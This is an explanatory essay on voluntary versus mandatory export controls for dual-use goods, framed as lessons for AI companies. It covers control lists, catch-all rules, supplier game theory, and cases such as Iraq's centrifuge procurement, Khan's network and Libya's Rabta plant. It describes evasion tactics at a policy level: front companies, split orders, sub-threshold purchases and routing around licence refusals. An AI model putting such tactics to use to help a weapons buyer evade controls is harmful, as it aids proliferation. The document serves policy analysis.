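# Voluntary Self-Policing and Mandatory Controls in Dual-Use Trade, and What the Record Means for AI Companies

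## What separates voluntary self-policing from mandated controls?

Dual-use items are goods, materials, technology and software that have ordinary civilian uses but can also help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most suppliers don't want to arm anyone. They sell pumps, solvents, valves and lasers to factories and laboratories, but occasionally a customer is not what it seemed. Governments respond with export licensing, and some companies add their own checks. Self-policing means checks and refusals that a company or industry adopts without a legal duty. A mandated control is a check, licence or refusal that the law requires and backs with penalties. Developers of advanced AI models now face a similar choice over capabilities that could help someone make such weapons, which is one reason to study how older trades have managed.

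### A pump and a solvent

Manufacturers use high-vacuum pumps to coat glass and make electronics. Uranium enrichment also needs vacuum equipment (Hund and Seward, *Self-Regulation to Promote Nonproliferation*, 2011). Enrichment raises the concentration of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can fuel a power reactor or, at much higher levels, a weapon. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that coordinate their nuclear trade rules, has therefore agreed on which pumps count as sensitive. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover pumps that meet all three of these conditions: the inlet is at least 380 millimetres across, the pump moves at least 15 cubic metres of gas a second, and it can reach a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals, about one part in 7.6 million of normal air pressure.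 A pump with a 370-millimetre inlet falls outside the list, although it may be nearly as useful to an enrichment plant.

The chemical counterpart is thiodiglycol, a solvent widely used by ink makers. It is also a precursor (a chemical ingredient) of sulphur mustard, the blister agent. *Chemical weapons*, a guide from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, mentions both uses. Thiodiglycol is the first entry in the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), which identifies chemicals by name and registry number, so there is no performance threshold to dispute.

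Documents of this kind, called control lists, are not themselves law. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Commission, whose participants take on no legally binding obligations, according to the US government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024). An entry binds exporters once a government copies it into national law. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses a letter code under an entry to record where it was copied from, with A for the Australia Group and N for the nuclear dual-use list.

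Any control list omits some items that a weapons programme could use, and buyers can read the list to see what it omits. Governments therefore add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, suspects or is told that it may serve a weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for such a rule in every member's legislation. Under this rule, the 370-millimetre pump usually needs no licence if it is going to a glass coater, but it does need one if the exporter suspects that the customer is enriching uranium for a bomb. Officials can apply a list by measuring the product, but they can apply a catch-all only if they or the exporter know something about the customer. The exporter is usually the one who has met the customer, so even this mandatory control relies on the exporter's own judgement.

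### One order, from enquiry to shipment

Suppose a British pump maker receives an email from a foreign trading firm asking for six large pumps. The company must check whether the pumps are on the control list. It must also be careful how it replies, because the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* warns that even pre-contract talks may need a licence if they go into the detailed technical specifications of a nuclear, biological or chemical product. ("WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.) General conversation about what the equipment can do doesn't require a licence.

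The same guidance lists warning signs to look for during the enquiry: a customer who will not discuss the end use, declines routine installation, offers an unusually high price or a lump sum in cash, or orders more than the stated purpose needs. If the company suspects a weapons use, it must by law notify the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the British licensing office, and apply for a licence even if the pump is unlisted.

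American rules explain most plainly how hard a company must look before it can say that it suspected nothing. Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter has no duty to verify what a customer says unless an express rule requires it or there are suspicious circumstances, which BIS calls "red flags". Once a red flag appears, the exporter must inquire. It may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the end use, and what one employee knows can make the whole firm liable. If the inquiry does not settle the doubt, the company must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

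That minimum is fairly low. A buyer with a plausible story and no odd requests meets it. A supplier is policing itself if it looks up the buyer's premises anyway, or refuses to sell to any trader who will not name the final user.

A British exporter applying for a standard individual licence must also submit an end-use undertaking completed by the buyer, according to the UK government's *End-user and stockist undertaking form (EUU) guidance* (2025). The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its member governments to obtain, before they authorise a transfer, a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item and an explicit assurance that it will not be used in a nuclear explosive or in fuel-cycle work outside international inspection. A signed promise is weak evidence from a buyer who intends to break it, which is presumably why British exporters with suspicions must consider what the item can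 do as well as what the customer says it is for. Exporters of unlisted goods can ask the licensing office for advice about a buyer, but ECJU's *NTE 2023/21 end user advisory service* (2023) states that they must still report any suspicion, whatever advice they receive.

The government decides whether to grant an export licence. British officials weigh whether the destination has a weapons programme, how much the item would help it, whether they have concerns about the buyer or any middleman, and whether the stated use is credible. Even if it is, they can refuse a licence because they doubt the buyer's intentions. The exporter may appeal a refusal. A licence permits the sale but does not require it, so a company that still dislikes the order can turn it down.

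Many shipments leave without an official reviewing the particular order. Bauer and Bromley's *The role of industry in dual-use and arms trade control* describes the spread of "general licences", which cover a set of items going to a set of destinations and need no prior application if the exporter meets the conditions. Exporters must keep records, for five years in the EU according to *Dual-use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the current regulation. But Bauer and Bromley found that in many states exporters do not systematically report how they use such licences. Governments reserve general licences for less sensitive trade, and Britain bars exporters from using its open general licences once weapons concerns arise, but someone in the company has to notice the concern.

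Whether anyone at a company notices a problem depends on its internal compliance programme, which is the staff, procedures and records it uses to check orders against export rules. These programmes are mandatory in some countries and voluntary in others. As of early 2016, Bauer and Bromley report, Romania and Hungary required dual-use exporters to have one, while Poland required one for arms exports and only recommended it for dual-use trade. German law made a senior manager personally liable for breaches. Elsewhere, companies have needed a programme to qualify for easier licensing. Under the 2021 EU rules, an exporter must have one to use the general authorisation for sending software and technology within its own corporate group, according to ECJU's *NTE 2021/12 new dual-use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021). Such incentives do not always persuade companies to take part. By the end of January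 2016, only 48 companies in 14 countries had joined an EU scheme that certified companies with sound programmes to receive defence goods under general licences, largely because firms could not see what they would gain.

### What the Security Council requires, and of whom

All of these national rules now rest on an international duty. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, binds every member state. It requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to control the materials that go into these weapons through secure storage, border enforcement, export and trans-shipment rules, end-user controls, and criminal or civil penalties for violations.

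The resolution obliges states, which must then bind companies such as pump makers through their own legislation. A government that has passed no such law is in breach of the resolution, but a company there that ships to a doubtful buyer is not. Governments vary widely in how fully they have complied.

The wording also leaves states considerable room. Controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution defines neither word. The Council "calls upon" states to develop control lists when necessary, urging them to do so rather than requiring it. The resolution still brings in the informal lists indirectly, because it defines "related materials" to include whatever "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" cover.

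The Council likewise only "calls upon" states to work with industry and inform companies of their obligations. Outreach under the resolution is voluntary for both states and companies. Its main forum has been the Wiesbaden Process, a series of conferences with companies, which began in Germany in 2012. The process led to the Botticelli project, an industry-led network launched in 2015 partly to help smaller firms set up compliance programmes. According to a meeting record of the UN Security Council's 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, states remain ultimately responsible and outreach exists to support them.

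### Between the two poles

Controls on dual-use trade range from pure self-policing to pure legal compulsion. Two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried to map the voluntary part of this range for nuclear, radiological and dual-use companies in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation* (Hund and Elkhamri, 2005). Their continuum begins with a code of conduct, which is easy to adopt, and runs through written procedures, reporting and internal audits to third-party certification. They saw self-regulation as an addition to government regulation and drew lessons from the diamond, fertilizer, cement and chemical industries. Extending their continuum slightly at both ends gives the full range.

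The most voluntary form of self-policing is a single company's own policy. Hund and Seward report that AREVA, the French nuclear company, wrote nonproliferation into its charter of values. A charter can change how staff behave, but it does not bind competitors, and outsiders have little way to tell whether it has changed any sales.

An industry code extends the same expectation to many firms. After bombers had used ammonium nitrate fertilizer in several attacks, including Oklahoma City in 1995, The Fertilizer Institute, a US trade body, launched a campaign in 2004. It urged everyone handling the material to adopt security plans, keep transaction records and alert the authorities to suspicious activity. Companies that make DNA to order later formed a consortium with a shared code for screening orders.

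Codes are harder to ignore when somebody checks compliance. Of Hund and Elkhamri's cases, Responsible Care comes closest to a code with outside audits. The chemical industry created it in 1985 after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Member companies must implement it, and it includes checklists, performance indicators and verification procedures. National programmes were at different stages in 2005, so membership meant more in some countries than in others.

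A purchasing condition puts pressure on sellers by requiring buyers, or recipients of public money, to buy only from suppliers that meet a standard. The diamond trade adopted one after campaigners showed that rebel armies were funding wars with rough stones. Members of the World Diamond Council may not buy from firms whose invoices lack certification under the Kimberley Process, the scheme for tracking rough diamonds. A dealer who rejects the scheme can trade only on the black market. But this is weak evidence that voluntary self-policing works, because governments enforce the certificates and the industry had earlier evaded UN embargoes by pleading ignorance.

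The most binding controls are legal duties backed by penalties. An exporter who ships weapons-related items from Britain without the correct licence commits a crime and can go to prison for up to ten years.

### Four tests of whether an arrangement works

A law that nobody enforces can achieve less than a code that companies take seriously, so where an arrangement falls between voluntary and mandatory does not determine how well it works. Four tests help assess both laws and codes.

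A scheme can cover most of an industry's output and still miss some suppliers. Hund and Elkhamri report that companies making over 85% of the world's chemicals belonged to the body behind Responsible Care, and that participants in the Kimberley Process accounted for about 99.8% of rough diamond production. But someone seeking a chemical weapons precursor may need only one willing seller, so the remaining chemical producers could matter more than all the members. Laws leave similar gaps when they stop at a border. UN investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries then imposed controls, but the controls differed, and attempts to evade them soon followed. The Australia Group began in 1985 to close those gaps.

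A supplier can belong to a voluntary scheme or be subject to a law and still carry out poor checks. Hund and Elkhamri cite a University of Georgia survey of 120 leading US exporters of military and dual-use goods, who scored an average of 76 out of 100 on an index of good compliance practice. More than 81% of respondents called lack of knowledge about export controls an important cause of violations. These were large, experienced firms operating under mandatory rules, and the average exporter probably did worse.

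**Detection of cheating.** Nearly 54% of the surveyed companies had reported their own violations, and nearly 27% had received a government warning letter. These figures are hard to interpret because a high rate of self-reporting may reflect careless exporters, honest ones, or both, and it doesn't count the violations that stayed hidden. Audits and inspections can find some of those. Tips from other suppliers can too, but Hund and Seward found companies reluctant to pass on suspicious requests, partly because they feared the government would hold them responsible for any wrongdoing.

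**Effect on a determined buyer.** This is the hardest test to pass, because a refused buyer can try another company or country, order a pump just below the control threshold, or buy through a respectable intermediary. Hund and Seward judged that the American catch-all controls did not deal adequately with middlemen and front companies. A refusal may still usefully delay a weapons programme and raise its costs, but how much it does so depends heavily on who hears of it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group encourages its member governments to share information about catch-all denials. Hund and Seward proposed something similar for companies, which could report illicit requests anonymously to an independent body that would warn the other members not to fill the order.

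## Why would a supplier refuse a profitable order when a rival may fill it?

A warning about a bad customer helps only if the suppliers who receive it turn the customer away. Each supplier that refuses gives up a profit, while the whole trade shares any benefit. A supplier free-rides when it gains from its competitors' restraint without showing any itself. A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation to free-ride can be and what would remove it.

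### Two suppliers and one order

Suppose two firms make the same pump and receive the same suspicious enquiry. The order would earn a profit of 100. If either firm fills it, there is some chance that the pumps reach a weapons programme, the sale becomes public, and the government imposes severe regulation on the whole industry. That regulation would hurt both firms, whichever made the sale. Its expected cost, the damage multiplied by the chance that it happens, is 60 for each firm. If both are willing to sell, they split the order and earn 50 each, not counting that expected cost.

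| One firm's result | Rival refuses | Rival sells |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refuses | 0 | −60 |
| Firm sells | 40 | −10 |

If the rival refuses, selling brings in 100 and costs 60 in backlash, leaving a gain of 40, while refusing earns nothing. If the rival sells, the backlash costs the firm 60 even if it refuses, but taking half the order reduces its loss to 10. Selling therefore pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms sell and each loses 10. They would have lost nothing if both had refused, but each firm ignores the 60 that its sale costs the other.

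A larger backlash would, by itself, deter a firm only if the firm trusted its rival to refuse. If the backlash cost each firm 120, a firm that sold alone would lose 20, so it would refuse if it expected its rival to refuse. But if it expected its rival to sell, it would sell too, because it would lose 70 with half the order and 120 with none. An even larger backlash wouldn't change that choice, because once the rival sells, the firm suffers the damage whether or not it sells too.

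A penalty that falls only on the seller does change the decision. In the original example, selling is better than refusing by 40 when the rival refuses and by 50 when the rival sells, so an expected penalty above 50 makes refusal the better choice in both cases. If the authorities catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 500, or five times the profit on the order. If they catch one in fifty, it has to exceed 2,500. A company with assets worth 300 cannot pay either sum, which is one argument for threatening its managers with prison. When the expected penalty is between 40 and 50, each firm will refuse if it believes the other will, and sell otherwise. A trade association that could build trust between them might then help, even with no power to punish anyone.

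Adding more suppliers does not raise the threshold of 50, because a firm that joins two willing rivals gets only a third of the order. More suppliers do make the sale more wasteful, though. With ten firms in the industry, a sale that earns 100 causes 600 of expected backlash.

The example leaves out conscience, which many managers have. A manager who would give up more than 50 to avoid arming a stranger will refuse the order without any law, so a strong enough scruple has the same effect as an expected penalty. But a firm that refuses alone gets the worst result in the table, and the customer still gets the pumps. This is one argument for making a precaution compulsory even where many firms already take it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that many DNA makers already screen their orders voluntarily and that a requirement would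 let them compete on equal terms with the rest.

The table also doesn't show that mandatory controls lead suppliers to refuse some honest buyers. A legal duty to resolve doubts about a customer makes every doubtful order more expensive to fill, even when the customer is honest. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quotes a trade specialist, Van de Heetkamp, as saying that American exporters had cancelled a number of transactions because they lacked the time, resources or ability to prove that a foreign customer was not breaking the rules. The extra checking could cost more than the sale was worth, and smaller firms were particularly wary.

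### The weakest supplier

Whether one firm's refusal achieves anything depends on the other firms. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) is not always the sum of what people contribute. In the extreme case, which economists call "weakest-link", it equals the smallest single contribution, as with a sea wall that protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Dual-use trade looks much like this when a buyer needs only one willing seller.

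Weakest-link problems can be easier to solve than other collective problems. Nobody can rely on someone else's larger contribution to make up for their own smaller one, so people have a reason to match each other. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who contributed in turn. As theory predicted, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under a "best-shot" rule, where only the largest contribution counts.

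The two pump makers do worse than that because restraint means giving up a large profit. A householder who neglects a sea wall saves some labour and gets wet. A supplier who breaks ranks earns 100 and bears only 60 of the damage. A firm gains by matching the others' restraint only if its own share of the harm is larger than the profit it gives up. That may well be so for a large company with a whole business at risk. A small trader with little to lose and one lucrative order may gain more by selling, and if the buyer can find him, his decision determines whether the buyer gets the goods.

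Some suppliers are states. In *Beyond Nonproliferation*, Ellis (2001) examined Russia, China and North Korea as secondary suppliers and judged that the traditional tools of nonproliferation had little effect on their trade beyond some delay, cost and stigma.

### A buyer who keeps asking

To estimate how much partial refusal delays a buyer, suppose that ten suppliers make an item and two of them would sell to anyone. If the buyer doesn't know which two, and asks the suppliers in random order without repeating any, finding a seller takes 11/3, or about 3.7, attempts on average. This is because the two sellers divide the eight refusers into three groups, those before the first seller, between the two, and after the second, which average 8/3 members each. The buyer therefore meets an average of 8/3 refusals before the first acceptance. Just over half of such buyers find a seller by the third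 attempt, and all of them do by the ninth.

| Willing suppliers out of ten | Average approaches needed | Buyers refused at first approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 80% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 90% |
| 0 | no sale | 100% |

If 80% of suppliers refuse an order, the buyer takes longer to find a seller but can still make the purchase. If half refuse, the buyer has to approach, on average, less than one more supplier than if none did. Refusals prevent the sale only when every supplier refuses.

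If every refusing supplier reports the enquiry, however, the authorities learn of 80% of these buyers from their first approach. Even if suppliers report only half of their refusals, about 64% of buyers are reported at least once before they find a seller. An industry in which two firms in ten will sell to anyone can still give fairly good warning, provided that officials act on the reports before the goods leave. BIS asks American manufacturers, exporters and shippers for such reports because they may well be the first parties a weapons buyer contacts.

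Governments have their own arrangement for buyers who try one country after another. Under the "no undercut" policy in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a participant must consult any other participant that has denied a licence for an essentially identical export before granting one itself. The second government can still approve the export after consulting. Whether two exports match depends on the item and the consignee, so a buyer who orders through a new front company may avoid the consultation requirement. The policy also excludes denials under catch-all controls, although the group encourages participants to share information about those. Because only a government's denial of a licence triggers consultation, a company's quiet refusal may protect other countries less than an official denial.

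A buyer who already knows which supplier is lax avoids both the delay and the alarm, because he approaches only that supplier and is not refused. The News International's *Unsung heroes*, a first-person account of Pakistan's centrifuge programme evidently written by its leader, A.Q. Khan, describes a similar case. The writer knew certain German equipment makers from his earlier work in the Netherlands, and an acquaintance represented them in Pakistan. A senior vice president and three colleagues visited, and the two sides soon became friendly. According to the account, nothing related to centrifuge plants was under embargo at the time, and the equipment left Germany with export permits. The suppliers may not have been lax by legal standards, but the buyer knew where to ask, so the eight refusers in the worked example would not have hindered him.

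### What honest customers would demand

The honest customers of a dual-use industry also have a stake in its precautions. A drug company that relies on made-to-order DNA could lose an important research tool if an attack led governments to shut the trade down. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (2012), v. Engelhardt and Maurer modelled the precautions that such customers would require of their suppliers. The paper is a draft with some proofs missing, but it is a rare formal treatment of the problem.

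Their model has two stages. Customers first settle on one level of precaution, such as a standard for checking buyers, that every supplier must apply. Suppliers and customers then trade, and prices and quantities adjust. Because customers choosing a standard will anticipate the prices it will produce, v. Engelhardt and Maurer solve the trading stage first. Each added unit of precaution reduces the probability of a disaster by less than the one before. In the draft's worked cases, the probability is 1/(1 + r), where r is the level of precaution. The first unit cuts the probability from 1 to 1/2, while the ninth cuts it only from 1/9 to 1/10.

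Courts may hold suppliers liable for a disaster that their product caused, and customers risk a backlash that would wipe out their expected profits from the technology. Stricter precautions raise a supplier's running costs but lower its expected liability, and competition passes both costs on to customers through the price. If suppliers are liable for all the harm their product causes and nobody fears backlash, customers who want the lowest price will choose the same level of precaution as a planner who cares about everyone.

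In a simpler, invented example, each unit of precaution costs 4 and a disaster does 100 of damage. The combined cost of precautions and expected damage is lowest at r = 4, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If courts make suppliers pay for only a quarter of the damage, the price reflects less of the danger, so customers choose r = 1.5 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%.

With backlash, a disaster would destroy another 300 of value. Customers would bear a third of that loss, and the rest of society, including patients who never get a new drug, would bear the remainder. Customers respond by raising precautions from 1.5 to about 4.6, but the best level for society rises from 4 to 9 because a disaster now destroys 400 of value in total. The shortfall therefore grows from 2.5 units to 4.4. This is the sense in which v. Engelhardt and Maurer conclude that backlash is never an adequate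 substitute for full liability and makes matters worse.

Their conclusion is about economic waste. A reader who cares mainly about weapons may draw a different one, because in the same calculation the threat of backlash cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 18%. The claim that backlash always widens the shortfall also looks too strong. v. Engelhardt and Maurer argue for it without a formal proof, and if customers stood to bear nine-tenths of the 300, the shortfall would shrink to about 1.4. That fits their other finding that customers with more market power choose standards closer to the social optimum. A company that captures most of the value of a new drug loses most of that value if the research tool disappears, so it has more reason to protect the tool. Its chosen standard would match the social optimum exactly only if it were a monopolist that captured all of the value.

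Shared backlash did not restrain the two pump makers, because neither could bind the other. The same kind of backlash has an effect here because the customers set one rule for every supplier. Much therefore depends on whether customers can impose such a rule.

The draft also covers attempts by established suppliers to keep newcomers out, but it contradicts itself about which standard would do this. Its abstract, like that of another version of *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, states that established suppliers may deter entry by proposing a high standard. The proposition and graphs in the body support a low one. The argument there is that a supplier risks selling to a terrorist as soon as it opens for business, however little it sells, so expected liability behaves like a fixed cost. Strict precautions reduce that cost and let small firms survive, while lax precautions leave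 it so high that only a firm with large sales can cover it. v. Engelhardt and Maurer advise customers to prefer the stricter proposal when newcomers support it, because a newcomer would hardly ask for a standard it could not afford.

They illustrate this with the 2009 dispute over DNA standards, in which newcomers backed the stricter code, but that code was not a neutral test case because Maurer helped formulate it, according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. Strict rules have had the opposite effect elsewhere. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, reports that European supermarkets' food safety standards were burdensome enough to drive many small farmers out of the market. The difference probably lies in the kind of cost. The draft treats precaution as making each unit more expensive to produce. Small suppliers suffer most when a firm must instead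 hire a specialist or buy a screening system before it can take its first order.

### Where the model and the trade part company

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that suppliers are fully liable, which is far from what chemical weapons victims have experienced. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit considered a class action over mustard gas attacks on Kurds in northern Iraq in the late 1980s. The plaintiffs alleged that Alcolac, a chemical manufacturer, had sold Saddam Hussein's government thiodiglycol, which is used as an ink solvent and to make mustard gas. The court held that one of the two statutes they relied on did not apply to corporations. The other covered aiding and abetting only when the helper acted purposefully, and the court found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to show this. A supplier that was merely careless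 therefore seems to have little to fear from such a suit.

No DNA maker could pay full damages for the worst disasters, even if a court ordered it to. AEI puts the cost of COVID-19 to the US economy in the trillions of dollars.

v. Engelhardt and Maurer also assume that buyers with bad intentions pick suppliers at random, so that liability falls evenly across the industry. Khan's account describes a buyer who did not. They recognise the difficulty in a footnote: if terrorists know which supplier is lax they will go there, and that supplier's expected liability will rise faster than the others'. This helps their argument as long as courts make the lax supplier pay. Where courts don't, the lax supplier simply collects the order.

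Finally, in the model, risk does not grow with sales. That is reasonable for a terrorist who needs to obtain a piece of DNA once, but less so for a government's weapons programme. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, a document attributed to Pakistan's main intelligence agency, describes production drawings being sent to several European countries for the manufacture of thousands of components. A programme like that places repeated orders, so a supplier's exposure grows with the business it accepts.

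### When large buyers can impose a standard

Customers rarely agree on how careful their suppliers should be, but Maurer argues that they don't have to. Maurer studied private standards for tuna, fisheries, lumber, coffee, food and DNA, and found the same market structure behind them. At least one very large buyer faced many smaller suppliers with thin profit margins and high fixed costs. Such a supplier needs steady sales to survive, so it may go out of business if a large buyer leaves, while the buyer is only inconvenienced.

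Suppose a market has 100 orders a year, and a supplier has fixed costs of 200 and makes 10 on each order, so it needs 20 orders to break even. Buyers who place 85 of the orders refuse to deal with any supplier that does not apply a screening standard to every customer. The remaining buyers would accept less screening, but their 15 orders bring in only 150, which is too little to cover a supplier's fixed costs. They therefore have to buy from suppliers that meet the standard. If the insistent buyers placed only 70 orders, the other 30 could support a lax supplier. The critical mass in this market is therefore just over 80%, and it will differ in other markets.

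Maurer argues that malicious buyers give the large customers more leverage, because the risk of selling to such a buyer acts like an additional fixed cost, which is hard for a supplier with few sales to bear. *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, Maurer's 2014 article in The Regulatory Review, says that suppliers that try to specialise in customers who don't want the standard "actually lose money".

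This argument has a gap where weapons are concerned, because the illicit buyer is also a customer and may pay very well. In the example, a lax supplier with 15 ordinary orders falls short by 50. One suspicious order that earns 100 would turn that shortfall into a profit of 50.

The best evidence for buyer power comes from consumer goods. After newspapers reported that tuna boats were killing dolphins, StarKist, the largest tuna processor, announced that it would buy only dolphin-safe fish. Two competitors followed almost immediately, and the three together had 84% of US canned tuna sales. Maurer reports that dolphin deaths from fishing had fallen from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. In lumber, the big home improvement chains pressured large suppliers, but builders in a more competitive market kept buying the cheapest wood from small landowners. Coffee companies have bought only about a fifth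 of the beans grown to their shared standard, so growers have little reason to keep meeting it.

These buyers mostly feared losing shoppers, who can quickly switch brands. Hardly anyone choosing a windscreen considers who else bought pumps from the glass coater's supplier. Honest buyers of dual-use items may care about losing the technology, as in the model, but they cannot easily see whether a supplier is keeping its promise. StarKist's partners could check by putting inspectors on boats and docks. A drug company can test the DNA it receives, but it would need access to other customers' orders to learn whether the supplier had screened them.

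Synthetic DNA probably comes closest to Maurer's conditions. Large pharmaceutical firms buy it, and they have a great deal to lose from a ban. Other big users divide their orders among several suppliers. Ginkgo Bioworks, which engineers organisms, has described continuing relationships with the DNA makers Genscript and Gen9 and an agreement with a third, Twist. Such a buyer can credibly threaten to move its business, but it may not use that power to set conditions. Maurer reports that the drug maker AstraZeneca plainly wanted DNA suppliers to regulate themselves but carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort.

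American competition law may discourage buyers from agreeing to boycott lax suppliers, because a court might see the boycott as a cartel rather than a safety measure. Maurer describes the doctrine on private standards as confused, and notes that in 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which garment manufacturers punished retailers for breaches of "business ethics".

Chemicals such as thiodiglycol seem more like lumber, because the product is the same whoever makes it. If the suppliers who serve the big ink companies refuse an order, other producers and traders can still fill it. For specialised nuclear equipment, the buyer with the most leverage may be a government. Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, a foreign manufacturer, adopted a company-wide policy of screening customers after the US government used its purchasing power to press for one, according to v. Engelhardt and Maurer. But a weapons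 programme can also be a large customer. According to the document that Fox News published, Dutch, British, French, Swiss, German and other suppliers came regularly to Dubai to discuss offers and orders with Khan's network.

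## What did suppliers do when export laws were weak?

Iraq in the 1980s was the kind of customer that can weaken restraint across a whole trade, because it paid well, was patient, and sometimes bought into useful suppliers that ran short of money. Its purchases are unusually well documented. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to dismantle its weapons programmes, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent years working out what it had bought and from whom. They checked Iraq's own account against the records of suppliers, trade officials and intelligence agencies. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, used the results to reconstruct how individual sales happened.

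### Iraq's nuclear purchases

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and Iraq's engineers realised early that they could not make the parts accurately enough. They decided to buy finished parts for 50 machines, the tools to make more, and enough special materials for a few thousand. They divided the drawings among four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Iraq had already ordered machine tools from some of these firms, and it asked for the parts as samples to show what the tools could do. This was a normal request from a buyer of machine tools, and a firm that saw only one drawing might not have recognised that the part was for a centrifuge.

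H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven people and sales of about 1 million Deutschmarks in 1984, had less excuse. In 1987 Iraq offered it a contract worth 27.4 million Deutschmarks, including 7 million in profit, for machines that form thin steel tubes for missiles. The owners almost turned it down, but only because no bank would lend them the money to build the machines. An Iraqi company then lent them 5.5 million and took half the firm. H&H went on to supply missile parts, introduce the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts, and agree to provide a machine tool for centrifuge rotors. A supplier can hardly police its main customer when that customer is also its co-owner.

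Iraq did the same on a larger scale in Britain, where it secretly bought the toolmaker Matrix Churchill through a chain of holding companies. According to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade, the European firms Iraq bought came to depend on its orders and grew more willing to break export laws. The site's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that Matrix Churchill made more than 600 centrifuge components in 1989 and early 1990. The company deceived British licensing officials about its exports, but the criminal case against its managers collapsed because the government had known what the exports were really for. One senior manager had been informing British intelligence.

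The clearest claim that suppliers knew what they were selling concerns two much larger German companies, Degussa and Leybold. In 1987 an Iraqi team asked them for a foundry, supposedly for working tungsten but really for shaping uranium into bomb components. German companies had at first responded to Iraq's enquiries by asking what the equipment was for and pointing out that it needed export licences. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi team, recalled that Degussa and Leybold then said openly that they knew the equipment was "not for peaceful purposes" and helped to devise cover stories. They bid about $120 million. Hamza's superiors rejected the offer, partly because they feared that German staff on the site would expose it. This account comes from one side only, and Hamza wondered for a time whether the companies were spying for the West. If it is accurate, they were offering to evade a licence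 requirement they understood. Leybold later reformed under new managers.

At Interatom, another German firm, 22 members of the centrifuge programme took a course in 1989. They disguised their interest by asking for training at vacuum levels they knew Interatom could not offer, then pretending to settle for the range they wanted. One Interatom official became suspicious and raised his concern with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful. Nothing in Albright's account suggests that Interatom broke the law.

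The sale of 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuge rotors, is the clearest example of a legal gap mattering more than anyone's scruples. A French dealer offered the steel in 1988, then reported trouble getting a licence to export it to Iraq and volunteered to find another source. The order went through a Pakistani middleman based in Britain to the Austrian steelmaker Boehler, which needed no licence because of loopholes in Austrian law. Neither Boehler nor the middleman faced prosecution. Boehler's officials nevertheless seem to have labelled the shipment "tool steel", and a former inspector said they thought it was going to Pakistan, which was also enriching uranium. Bunn writes in *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture* that some of the key discussions took place in a Paris strip club and that everyone involved understood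 the purchase to be corrupt.

Bunn also describes how sellers justified their sales. Some members of A.Q. Khan's network believed that spreading nuclear weapons more widely would prevent wars. Others excused their sales by saying that somebody else would sell if they didn't, as the two pump makers do in the worked example. This was true in the maraging steel case, where a licensing obstacle in France only moved the order to Austria.

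Many other sales to Iraq needed licences and got them. The US Commerce Department approved more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use items, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. An exporter holding one of those licences could reasonably say that the government had looked at the sale and allowed it.

### Imhausen and the plant at Rabta

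German law strictly controlled exports of equipment for making chemical weapons but left gaps for know-how and services. After reports that German firms were helping Iraq, the government made important precursors subject to licensing in May 1984. That August it broadened the rule for chemical plants, which had required a licence only for equipment "specially designed" to make poison agents. The new rule covered any equipment suitable for making mustard gas, organophosphorus compounds (the family that includes nerve agents) or other highly toxic substances. But a company could still sell the know-how to build the same plant without a licence, and a German engineer could help build it in Libya without committing an offence.

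In November 1984, Imhausen-Chemie, a company in Lahr, West Germany, signed a 32.4 million mark contract with a Hong Kong firm, Pen Tsao, to supply designs and technical data for what it called a pharmaceutical plant. The plant was at Rabta in Libya. In a report to parliament, West Germany's federal government judged that Libya had intended the plant for chemical weapons from the outset (Bundesregierung, 1989).

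The government had an early warning in July 1985, when the German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that specialists working on Imhausen's project doubted it was really for Hong Kong. The client wanted glass pipes instead of steel and was keeping the location secret, and somebody had mentioned Libya. The licensing office checked its files and found no applications from Imhausen. The foreign intelligence service replied that many German companies could build such a plant and that glass pipes proved nothing. The government took the matter no further until American officials named Imhausen in May 1988. Customs investigators began covert inquiries that August, and prosecutors opened a formal case only in January 1989, three and a half years after the tip.

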